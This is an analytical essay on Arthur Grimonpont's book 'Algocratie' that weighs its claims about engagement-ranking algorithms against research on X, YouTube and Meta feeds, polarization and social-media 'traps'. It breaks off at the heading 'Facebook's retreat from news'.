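# Arthur Grimonpont's "Algocratie": recommendation algorithms, freedom and democratic debate

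## The book, its author and its argument in outline

*Algocratie: Vivre libre à l'heure des algorithmes* ("Algocracy: living free in the age of algorithms") is an essay by the French engineer Arthur Grimonpont about the power that social media companies hold over public information. Actes Sud published it in 2022 and reissued it in paperback in 2025. The essay focuses on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. Grimonpont argues that a few companies have built this software to hold people's attention, and that it favors bad information over good and harms personal freedom and democratic debate. He wants citizens to take control of the rules for ranking information.

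A newspaper editor chooses one front page for every reader, while software on Facebook, TikTok or X puts together a different page for each person. The French researcher David Chavalarias, in Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026), points out that platforms filter both the information that reaches a user and who receives that user's messages. People who publish on a platform therefore depend on its ranking as much as people who read there. Grimonpont first ran into the problem when publishing on a platform himself.

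### From food to feeds

Grimonpont worked on food before he wrote about algorithms. With the ecologist Félix Lallemand, he coordinated *Vers la résilience alimentaire* (2020), a report on how French local authorities could keep their populations fed through climate change, soil degradation and the depletion of energy supplies. Its credits describe him as a research engineer in regional planning. The report was published by the association Les Greniers d'Abondance ("the granaries of plenty"), and *Algocratie* came out during his years there. Some months later, in March 2023, he signed a page as the association's president and co-founder in the booklet that contains Deroche-Leydier's article *La résilience alimentaire*.

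By December 2023 Grimonpont, an engineer and consultant, had become a project manager at Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press freedom organisation, according to the seminar notice for the Reuters Institute's *Exploring RSF's new AI charter for journalism* (2023). In June 2025 he was head of RSF's office for artificial intelligence and global issues, according to an interview in the Catalan newspaper Ara, *We're trapped on social media just because everyone else is using it* (2025).

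In the same interview, he traces his interest in the subject to a study of climate change and food production. His association had put time and money into the study, which he says was 3,000 pages long, with a source for every figure. He says the platforms' algorithms did not promote it because it did not catch the public's attention at once.

That number does not match the study he probably means, the second edition of the report by Les Greniers d'Abondance (September 2020), which has 184 pages. Grimonpont does not name the study, but the 2020 report fits the rest of his description. Footnotes support its figures, and outside specialists in farming, logistics and planning read the drafts. The contributors all worked unpaid, so the money must have been spent on something other than salaries. The larger figure is most likely a slip of speech or translation. The English text of the interview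 has at least one other number that cannot be right as it stands. In it, Facebook's amplification of news quadruples between 2018 and 2024, but Grimonpont calls the change possibly the largest act of censorship in history, which makes sense only if the amplification fell.

The study's failure is weak evidence against the platforms. Grimonpont gives no figures for how many people they showed it to, and a technical report for local councils might have found few readers on any channel. He grants that someone might say this kind of content is not for social networks, but he tells Ara that one could equally say the networks are not set up to put important content first. He would therefore count the study's failure against the platforms even if their software had predicted the public's interest perfectly. He is making a claim about what a ranking ought to reward, which view counts could not settle.

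Grimonpont applies some of his reasoning about food to recommendation algorithms. He argues in his page of the 2023 booklet that the efforts of farmers, citizens and councils will stay marginal unless large-scale policy changes the rules. He makes much the same point to Ara about media literacy: teaching people to check what they read is necessary, but it is an individual answer to a structural problem. He also compares a feed of recommended videos to a restaurant that offers no menu and brings each customer the burgers and sugar they cannot resist.

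### Editions and structure

The first edition has 276 pages and belongs to Actes Sud's series "Domaine du possible". One Canadian bookseller lists it with a different subtitle, as *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes* (2022), perhaps a working title that stayed in the trade's databases. The same listing dates its release to 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Llibres del Segle published a 340-page Catalan translation, *Algoritmocràcia*, in 2023. The Catalan publisher promises readers "irrefutable data" on the harm that social networks do, along with mechanisms to correct it, which is a large promise because researchers still disagree about basic effects.

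The French paperback came out on 27 August 2025 and has 352 pages. Its catalogue entry, Grimonpont, Herrmann and Jancovici's *Algocratie* (2025), lists Lou Herrmann and Jean-Marc Jancovici alongside Grimonpont without giving either of them a role. Jancovici is a French engineer with a large public following on energy and climate. Both Ara and the Reuters Institute name only Grimonpont as the author. Booksellers' databases often list preface writers and illustrators as authors, and the first edition was illustrated. A preface by one and drawings by the other would explain the entry, but that is a guess.

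The paperback's 76 extra pages don't show that Grimonpont updated the text, because its pages are smaller. They measure 11 by 17.7 centimetres, compared with 14 by 19 in the first edition, so each has about 27% less area. At the same density of print, the original text would fill about 377 of the smaller pages, more than the paperback has. The publisher's description also mentions no new chapter or afterword. It seems safest to treat the paperback as the 2022 book in a cheaper format and to look to interviews for Grimonpont's views on later events.

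The publisher's description of Grimonpont and colleagues' paperback presents a problem and then a remedy. According to the publisher, five billion people have unknowingly let a few technology companies organise their social, political and cultural life. Social networks have become the main way people reach information, and the algorithms that build their feeds govern "the world of ideas". The publisher says the contest for attention follows a rule of *la sélection par le pire* (the selection of the worst), by which ignorance, lies and excess win out over knowledge, honesty and nuance.

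They win "by default", which implies that the outcome does not come from human nature alone and that somebody can change it. The description then cites the poet Hölderlin's line that what saves us grows where the danger grows, and introduces the goal of a *démocratie de l'information*. This "information democracy" would put the rules that rank information under democratic control. A similar phrase appears in Grimonpont's earlier field, where Les Greniers d'Abondance refer in their report to "food democracy", a concept that links food to social justice and citizenship.

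### The argument in four claims

The argument that Actes Sud summarises, and that Grimonpont makes again in interviews, comes down to four claims, each leaning on the one before:

1. Platforms earn their money from people's attention.
2. Their recommendation algorithms therefore rank content by engagement.
3. Ranking by engagement favours poor information over good.
4. People and democracies lose freedom as a result.

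Grimonpont's first claim is that, as businesses, social media platforms are closer to gigantic shopping malls than to public squares where citizens meet and argue, which is how the heads of these companies like to describe them. He says the platforms push as much advertising at visitors as will fit. He told Ara that five billion people spend two and a half hours a day on social media, which would come to 12.5 billion hours daily. Advertisers pay for a share of that time.

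The second claim moves from how companies make money to how their software ranks content. Attention is hard to observe directly, so companies measure engagement instead, through clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and shares. Engagement ranking orders items by how much of this behaviour the software predicts they will produce. The claim assumes, without saying so, that a company living off attention does best by maximising engagement. But users can tire of a feed that constantly demands their attention, and advertisers can object to what appears next to their ads, so a company might limit engagement to protect its profits. The claim also matters more when the software controls a larger share of viewing. Grimonpont puts that share at almost 100% on TikTok, and at 70% on YouTube a couple of years before the interview.

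The third claim is that algorithms select the worst content, and most of the argument depends on it. Grimonpont argues that polarising, hateful and false content captures attention best because it shocks people. Nobody has to intend this result. He told Ara that most misinformation does not come from people who set out to manipulate others. Someone who says that the Earth is flat usually believes it, and benefits from algorithms that now amplify a theory the traditional media ignored. Deliberate manipulation also happens on a large scale, but he ranks it below the structural problem. This makes his position harder to dismiss as a conspiracy theory, and implies that catching propagandists would not fix much.

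The claim combines two ideas that are easily confused, that bad content gains visibility and that good content loses it. The fate of the food study could illustrate only the second. A platform might well do one without the other, for instance by filling feeds with harmless cat videos that crowd out both lies and science.

Both halves depend on how amplification is defined. It means the extra exposure an algorithm gives to content compared with a stated baseline. A common baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Grimonpont's examples use other baselines. He compares the platforms with traditional media for the flat Earth theory, and Facebook with its own past for its treatment of news. For the food study, his baseline is the attention the work deserved. Results measured against a chronological feed therefore could not confirm or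 refute all of these claims.

The fourth claim covers both a personal and a collective loss. Like the customer in the restaurant without a menu, people lose what one might call informational autonomy, the ability to decide what to learn about and from whom. Society also loses a shared basis for acting together. Grimonpont says that when no two people have the same information, even the most basic, a society trying to deal with climate change is like a ship crossing the Atlantic in a storm with no chart and a drunken captain. But the third claim does not establish the fourth, because people can scroll past a falsehood or read it without believing it. Showing that what appears in a feed changes what citizens think or how they vote requires separate evidence.

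The claims also depend on one another less than they seem to. A publicly owned platform with no advertising would still have the problem in the third claim if it ranked by engagement, so the rest of the argument could hold even if the first claim is wrong. But falsehoods could spread because people choose to follow those who tell them, in which case all the harm in the fourth claim might be real even though the ranking did little to cause it.

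### What "algocratie" means, and to whom

Grimonpont uses *algocratie* to mean rule over public information by the algorithms of private platforms. Other writers used the word before him and others have used it since, mostly to mean something else. The philosopher John Danaher's 2016 paper "The Threat of Algocracy" is about public decisions that algorithms make or heavily shape, such as which households a tax office audits. Danaher worries that these decisions lack legitimacy because citizens may be unable to understand them or take part in making them, even when the decisions are good. Grimonpont's complaint applies even when no state is involved, and it is partly that the results are bad.

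Vincent Magos's use of the word in *Résister à l'algocratie* is closer to Danaher's. He applies it to algorithms powerful and autonomous enough to make decisions without human intervention, and is mainly concerned with their effect on people who work in care and education. The Canadian listing of Grimonpont's own book by Actes Sud partly reflects this sense, as its summary calls for resistance to the "power and autonomy" of algorithms. The paperback's description omits that phrase and presents a handful of companies as being in charge.

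Grimonpont's book shares its main title with a shorter work, Hugues Bersini's *Algocratie* (2023), which has a preface by Gilles Babinet. Bersini's subtitle asks whether we are going to give power to algorithms, whereas Grimonpont holds that about five billion people have already done so.

"Rule" may not be the right word for what platforms do, since anyone can close TikTok, whereas a household cannot decline an audit. Grimonpont's answer, in an interview with Ara, is that people stay on social media because everyone else is there, and that leaving means losing friends or an audience. On this view, the power is real even though no law backs it. It is less clear that the power belongs to the algorithms, because in the same interview he complains that a single actor, "or a dictator", decides what happens on a platform. That sounds more like rule by owners who use software as their instrument.

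## How ranking by engagement decides what people see

Platform owners set the goal for their software, and the software, rather than the owners, picks the posts in each person's feed. Two of Grimonpont's four claims are that platforms rank by engagement because they sell attention, and that this ranking favours the worst content. Much of the evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter, which in 2023 became the first very large platform to publish substantial parts of its ranking code.

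### From advertising to the feed

A company funded by advertising benefits from engagement. People who see engaging posts when they log in are more likely to stay, as Messing (2023) explains in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, and the longer they stay, the more ads they see and the more data the company gets for choosing those ads. Ranking does seem to increase engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed raised engagement and also shifted political opinions.

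Platforms also use the data to train the ranking. In *Pay Attention*, a synthesis of more than 70 papers and books, Michel and Gandon (2024) describe platforms as offering free services in return for traces of behaviour. According to Google's 2021 defence of YouTube's recommendation system, *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube*, the system learns from more than 80 billion such signals every day, including clicks, viewing time, shares and likes.

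When someone opens the For You feed on X, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Some come from accounts the person follows, and models of the person's interests find the rest. The software then predicts how the person would react to each candidate, combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the person has already seen or that X has flagged as unsafe. Last, the software mixes in advertisements. Most posts never become candidates, so a post can go unseen without getting a low score.

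The score comes from a short formula:

score = sum of (weight of each action × its predicted probability)

An action is anything the platform chooses to count, such as a like or a reply. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking for a simulation, and they point out that the formula combines forecasts with a judgement. The probabilities are forecasts of what a user will do, which can be more or less accurate, and the weights reflect how much the company values each reaction. Grimonpont's demand for democratic control makes most sense when applied to the weights, because forecasts can be judged by their accuracy and don't need a vote.

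The user's reactions to the posts on the screen become new training data. The software can favour angry posts without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, explains that the models learn how to rank from records of past engagement, so if angry posts drew replies last month, similar posts will score well this month.

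An experiment with news items shows how such a loop can build up. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) compared a ranking by clicks that was the same for everyone with a personalised one that also gave a large reward to items readers had highlighted. With the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme items from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist readers hardly changed what they clicked on. The researchers switched on personalisation and the engagement reward together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Extremism rose on every topic, but the rise was not statistically significant for climate change, the subject that led Grimonpont to these questions.

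People who make content adapt too. Bekavac and Mayer mention a small number of blog posts that examine X's code for ways to reach more people. In one such guide, *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai promises to explain what the code means for anyone "trying to be seen on the platform". This adaptation makes the algorithm's influence harder to measure. If people have already learned to write angrily, a chronological feed will also contain angry posts, and comparing it with the ranked feed will miss part of the algorithm's effect.

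### A worked example

In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5. Li and Gao give these values, which match those in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. In the Landian News list, a reply that the post's author then engages with counts for 75, as much as 150 likes. Messing says a reply was worth 27 reposts, double the published ratio, probably because Twitter changed the file soon after its release.

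Suppose the software is choosing between a careful explanation of how a vaccine works and a post calling everyone who takes it a sheep. The weights below are Twitter's, but the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Explainer: probability | Explainer: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Repost | 1 | 3% | 0.03 | 2% | 0.02 |
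| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.0675 | 4% | 0.54 |
| Score | | | 0.1475 | | 0.58 |

The provocation scores almost four times as high as the explainer, even though the explainer would get more likes and reposts. The difference comes from replies, and the formula gives a furious correction the same weight as a thank-you. The provocation would not necessarily reach four times as many people, though. Narayanan warns that scores don't translate directly into reach, which depends on how users go on reacting.

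The formula also had negative terms. According to helloai, a predicted report to the moderators had a weight of about −369. If the predicted chance of a reader reporting the provocation were one in 500, it would lose 0.738 points and drop below the explainer. What the formula favours depends on its weights, so it need not favour the worst posts. In 2023 the weights heavily rewarded argument as long as few people complained.

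### What X has disclosed since 2023

The 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them, so outsiders could not run the system to see why a given post appeared. The weights came in a separate file because, as Narayanan notes, companies adjust them too often to keep them in the code. A large update in 2025 brought Grok, X's language model, into the moderation, labelling and ranking of posts. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision in that version back from the finished feed and found 13 points where the running code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

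X published a new version of the system on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In August the company added its ranking weights. Li and Gao report that a reply now counts for 5 instead of 13.5, and that X has kept the additive formula. If the other weights in the example stayed the same, the provocation would still score more than twice as high as the explainer. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the company also released details of its filters and announced a feature that shows users whether its ranking systems have affected their posts. The later releases may have closed some of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the 2025 code.

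### How much of people's viewing the software chooses

The weights matter more when the software chooses more of what people watch. Grimonpont's figure of 70% for YouTube dates from 2018, when, as Michel and Gandon note, Google revealed that videos recommended by its algorithms made up 70% of viewing time. In 2025 he told Ara that the figure was a couple of years old, but it was about seven. In 2021 Google wrote, less precisely, that recommendations drive more than half of views, ahead of channel subscriptions and searches. Both figures could be right, since one measures viewing time and the other measures views. Neither shows how often the software led people to videos they would not otherwise have watched, because YouTube's home page mixes recommendations with subscriptions, and a recommended video may well come from a channel the viewer already likes.

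Grimonpont gave Ara no source for the "almost 100%" figure for TikTok. It fits an app that opens on a stream of strangers' videos, but people also use TikTok to search and to follow friends, so the figure is better read as a description of the design than as a measurement.

Grimonpont also gave no source for his claim that five billion people spend two and a half hours a day on social media. Totals of this size often count accounts rather than people, and some people have several accounts. He told Ara that Facebook deletes six billion fake accounts a year, so there is reason to doubt any headcount based on accounts. His argument would still hold if the figure were much lower.

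### Does the algorithm favour anger?

The most direct test of "the selection of the worst" is Milli, Carroll and colleagues' *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order.

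The ranked posts expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings in the chronological feed varied). Among political posts, the gap was 0.75. The ranked posts also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24, and readers thought slightly worse of that side afterwards. Readers also felt a little happier after reading the ranked posts. The researchers had expected this, but it fits less well with Grimonpont's account.

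Participants also said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Overall, they rated the ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher, but they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the posts by what each person had asked for. Anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because posts from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. Grimonpont told Ara that people are perfectly aware when they consume poor content. He may be right, since the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly separated what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should put first. But the re-sorting result suggests that some of what people would choose on reflection might still strike him as poor.

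The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The ranked feed could also include strangers' posts, while the chronological one could not, so part of the extra anger may have come from which posts were eligible rather than how they were scored. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) by looking only at posts from accounts that people followed. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, asked about their values, and had a language model label the values that posts expressed, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and security.

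People's own values correlated positively with those in the posts of the accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values the algorithm amplified (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study. X's ranking thus seems to pull many people's feeds away from what they say they care about. The algorithm amplified tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted caring and concern for nature. A conservative reader could reasonably call that an improvement, so the mismatch does not show that the ranking favours the worst values.

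Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted agreed with their values, while the posts they replied to agreed much less, and for Democrats slightly disagreed. If people reply in order to argue, and the software counts a reply as a reason to show more of the same, the feed will fill with things to argue about. But the data are limited, because replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in a dataset with 961 labelled actions, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers also say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further than the paper in saying that users engage more with content they disagree with, even though the posts they liked and reposted agreed with their values.

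*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit that used AI agents in place of human participants, found a similar political asymmetry. For left-leaning users, X's ranked feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed, while for right-leaning users the two feeds contained about the same amount. A general tendency for attention to favour toxicity would not explain this difference, so part of it must come from something particular to X, perhaps who posts there now and whom they provoke.

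### Does it favour falsehood?

None of these results shows that ranking favours lies, since an angry post may report a real scandal and a calm one may sell a fake cure. Michel and Gandon link ranking to lies through emotion, noting that false stories often aim to provoke and that some research finds the angrier ones spread further. They also caution that it remains unclear whether negative emotions, even if they catch attention better, produce more engagement than positive ones.

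Li and Gao address the question more directly by simulating Twitter's ranking with posts from the 2024 American election, sorted by the credibility of the websites they linked to. Credibility is a rough measure of truth, since unreliable sites sometimes get things right. Posts with links to unreliable sites did not necessarily draw more engagement, but among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of it for unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones. Because the ranking formula adds all engagement together, enough quick likes and reposts can make up for missing replies. In the simulation, changing the formula's weights either barely reduced the advantage of unreliable sources or increased it. Holding a post back until it was predicted to draw enough replies and quotations did reduce that advantage, without lowering engagement.

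Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies often come from quarrels. Both could be right. If so, a high weight on replies would spread arguments while holding back links to unreliable sites, and X's cut in that weight from 13.5 to 5 might reduce arguments in the feed without making it more accurate. Grimonpont's phrase describes excess and lies as one problem with a single cause, but a platform might have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

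### YouTube's answer

Evidence from YouTube suggests that users bear more of the responsibility for what they see. In its 2021 text, Google cites then-recent research that concluded that YouTube's recommendations do not steer people towards extreme content, and that the news and politics they watch there reflect their own preferences. Milli and colleagues likewise cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. These studies are evidence against the idea that YouTube's software draws people towards extremes. They are less relevant to Grimonpont's wider claim, because extreme videos are not necessarily false or angry.

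Google defends the ranking itself by saying that YouTube stopped relying on raw engagement long ago. In 2012 it added viewing time to clicks, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of people who were not asked. Google concedes that viewers may be satisfied with a false video, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. Human raters therefore judge the reliability of news and information, and the system uses their ratings to demote what Google calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. After the company began demoting such videos in 2019, people in the United States spent 70% less time watching those recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

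Google also disputes that bad content is good for business. When YouTube demoted racy and tabloid-style videos, viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Many advertisers also refuse to appear beside borderline material. In response to Grimonpont's flat-Earth example, Google says that videos promoting the theory get far fewer views on average than those that say the Earth is round. But YouTube was already demoting the flat-Earth videos when Google made this comparison, which weakens it, and a few of them could still be very popular despite the low average.

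These numbers come from the company itself and are five years old. They are a better answer to the charge about falsehood than to the one about anger, since a video can be accurate and hostile without coming near the borderline. They also partly support Grimonpont's argument. If a change in the ranking could cut this viewing by 70%, then the earlier ranking had been supplying much of the audience, and the company had the means to stop it.

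## What engagement ranking does to freedom and democratic debate

Grimonpont's fourth claim is that a bad feed does damage because people can't easily replace it, quit the platform, or keep it from changing how they think. They lose control over what they see. They also lose the freedom to leave, because their friends and audiences stay behind. And citizens lose the shared facts they need to decide anything together. These losses don't always occur together. For example, someone who loves TikTok and has no wish to leave may still have no control over what it shows.

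### The square and the mall

When Ara's interviewer mentioned Elon Musk's claim that platforms protect pluralism by giving citizens a public forum, Grimonpont replied with his comparison between a public square and a shopping mall. The comparison covers more than advertising. Public authorities maintain a square under democratic rules, while a single owner runs a platform. People can wander around a square as they like, and they show their faces there, whereas platforms are full of fake accounts.

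The comparison with a mall works best on who makes the rules. X and Facebook have both changed their ranking without asking users, much as a mall's owner can move the shops overnight. But private ownership and advertising can't be enough to make a forum undemocratic, since privately owned newspapers full of advertisements have carried much of democratic debate. The comparison also makes the platforms look better than they are in one respect, because shoppers in a mall all pass the same windows and can see what they are ignoring, while users of a personalised feed cannot. In another respect it is unfair to them, or at least incomplete, because anyone can walk out of a mall.

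### Control over the feed

X users had some control in 2023 because they could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Before their experiment began, Gauthier and colleagues found that 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default. These participants may have preferred it, or they may never have changed the setting. The 24% on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for news.

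Switching back to a chronological feed may not undo the effects of ranking. Participants who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. If they had switched back at the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

This is good evidence that the software affects people's informational autonomy, but it is harder to say whether they lost any. Unlike the customers in Grimonpont's restaurant without a menu, they could choose which accounts to follow, and they chose ones the software had been showing them. People also discover writers they value through recommendations.

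### The freedom to leave

To show that users are trapped, Grimonpont told Ara about a University of Chicago study of "thousands of students". By his account, they wanted about 50 euros a month to stop using TikTok, but would pay 30 dollars if their friends left too. The study is Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). One of its four authors works at Chicago, and it covered a little over 1,000 students from 365 American universities. The results for TikTok users come from 371 people, and those for Instagram users from 235.

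The researchers asked about closing accounts for four weeks, under three different conditions.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted to quit when all other participating students are also offered money to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participating students, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |
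| Share who would pay for all to quit | 60% | 46% |

Grimonpont's numbers are closer to those in the October 2023 draft, where TikTok users wanted $59 to quit alone and would pay $28 for everyone to quit. The averages don't show that the median TikTok user would pay $10 to have everyone quit, while the median Instagram user would want to receive $10. Grimonpont mentions only TikTok, for which the evidence is stronger.

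Economists usually assume that people who use a product benefit from it. Bursztyn and colleagues show where this reasoning can fail. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth 0 to a student. Call the value of using TikTok when other students use it U, and the value of being left out while they use it N. TikTok is free, so the student will use it whenever U is greater than N. But the student benefits from its existence only if U is greater than 0. The trap is the case in between:

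N < U < 0

With the average figures for TikTok, U is −$24. Quitting alone would cost the student another $55, so N is −$79. The student is therefore right to stay on TikTok, even though they would be better off if it did not exist. This result does not require addiction or weakness of will.

The second row of the table casts doubt on Grimonpont's claim that people are trapped "just because everyone else is using it". If that were the whole reason, the payment students required to quit should have dropped close to zero once the other students were offered money to quit, but it dropped by less than a third. Some of the other students would have stayed, as would the rest of the world. Still, the result suggests that if people left together voluntarily, some would keep giving in to the temptation to return. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person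 gains by doing what leaves everyone worse off. This supports binding rules better than Grimonpont's own summary does.

The answers are credible because money was at stake. For the question about quitting alone, a computer would draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it exceeded the price that student had named. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a worthwhile offer. For the question about everyone, one student would decide for all participants at the university, but only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of its students. They did not reach that share at any university, so no mass shutdown took place. They acknowledge that their instructions, which made a shutdown sound likely, may come close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average.

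The researchers also asked users hypothetically whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, which reverses the order found when real money was at stake. The two results need not agree, because the hypothetical question involves no money and covers the whole world forever, rather than one campus for four weeks. Still, the reversal is a reason not to rely on any exact percentage. Both methods find that at least a third of users would rather the platform were gone. A general dislike of phones can't explain this, because only 5% wanted a world without map apps.

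The sample probably overstates discontent with Instagram. Of the active Instagram users who began the survey, 46% agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among those who agreed, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall share of about 47%.

None of this shows that ranking by engagement creates the trap. Students could feel just as left out of a chronological Instagram. In their 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok stayed mainly for fear of missing out. They recommend restricting design features, including algorithmic ones, that make this fear worse, but their experiment did not vary any such feature. *Measuring Markets for Network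 Goods* (2025), a related experiment by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues on the proposed American ban of TikTok, found that people value other social apps much more when everyone leaves TikTok than when they leave alone. A mass departure might therefore help a better platform, or it might just move users into another trap.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

The experiments most relevant to the harm to democratic debate change what people see and then measure what they think. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Guess and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably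 change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either.

The chronological feed was not obviously healthier. It showed people more untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. These changes could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions, so finding no overall effect does not mean that each part of the feed is harmless.

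*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of hostile political posts. The researchers used a browser extension, which didn't need X's permission, to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. It moved political posts up or down if they expressed any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and distrust of other people. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but the experiment was also short.

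Gauthier and colleagues instead tested X's own ranking, in their seven-week experiment with 4,965 users. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
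- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively

Across all questions about policy and current events, moving people from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted their answers 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Moving people the other way had no such effect. A shortage of participants can't explain the lack of effect, because about three times as many people had started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

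The accounts people follow are a likely explanation. Participants who came across conservative activists in the ranked feed followed them, and would keep seeing their posts without the ranking. The Meta experiment only switched the ranking off, so it could have missed an effect that had happened years earlier. But the two groups on X had chosen different feeds to begin with, and may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a desire for control.

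The experiments also measured different things. X's ranking changed opinions about current issues but not party loyalty or dislike of the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party, but they had picked out the posts most likely to affect those feelings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five new rankings in a large field experiment. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the researchers conclude that a ranking can do so without sacrificing engagement.

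The experiments are strong evidence that ranking has political effects, but they provide much less evidence that it weakens a shared basis of fact. A voter can come to care more about immigration without losing touch with reality, and persuasion is an ordinary part of democracy. Grimonpont worries about more than false beliefs. Citing Hannah Arendt, he told Ara that constant lying works by leaving people unable to believe anything. None of these experiments tested whether a feed has that effect over years.

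One result from X is evidence against his picture of citizens who no longer see the same information. In the chronological feed, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content shown to Democrats and 52.4% of that shown to Republicans and independents. In the ranked feed, the shares were 9.3% and 54.2%. The two groups saw very different political content in both feeds, though the gap was slightly smaller in the ranked one. But the ranking also cut posts from news organisations by 58%, and news reports are an obvious source of common facts.

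### The far right

When Ara asked why the populists gaining ground around the world are mostly on the far right, Grimonpont answered that algorithms amplify false, divisive and hateful content, and that far-right leaders use such content more than others do. On this account, algorithms help the far right indirectly, without anyone at the platforms needing to favour it.

X's ranking favoured the right in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3% more likely to. They also cite earlier research that found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its ranking in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. This makes Musk's politics less likely to be the whole explanation.

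But "conservative" covers far more than the far right, and none of these studies tested whether hateful language caused the advantage. The audit with AI agents described earlier gives some reason to doubt that it did, since X's ranking increased toxic content for left-leaning users but not for right-leaning ones. The effects on opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed, so the ranking may have strengthened views among people already open to them. An experiment on American X users cannot show whether the same applies to far-right parties in dozens of countries with different platforms and voting systems.

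### Facebook's retreat from news

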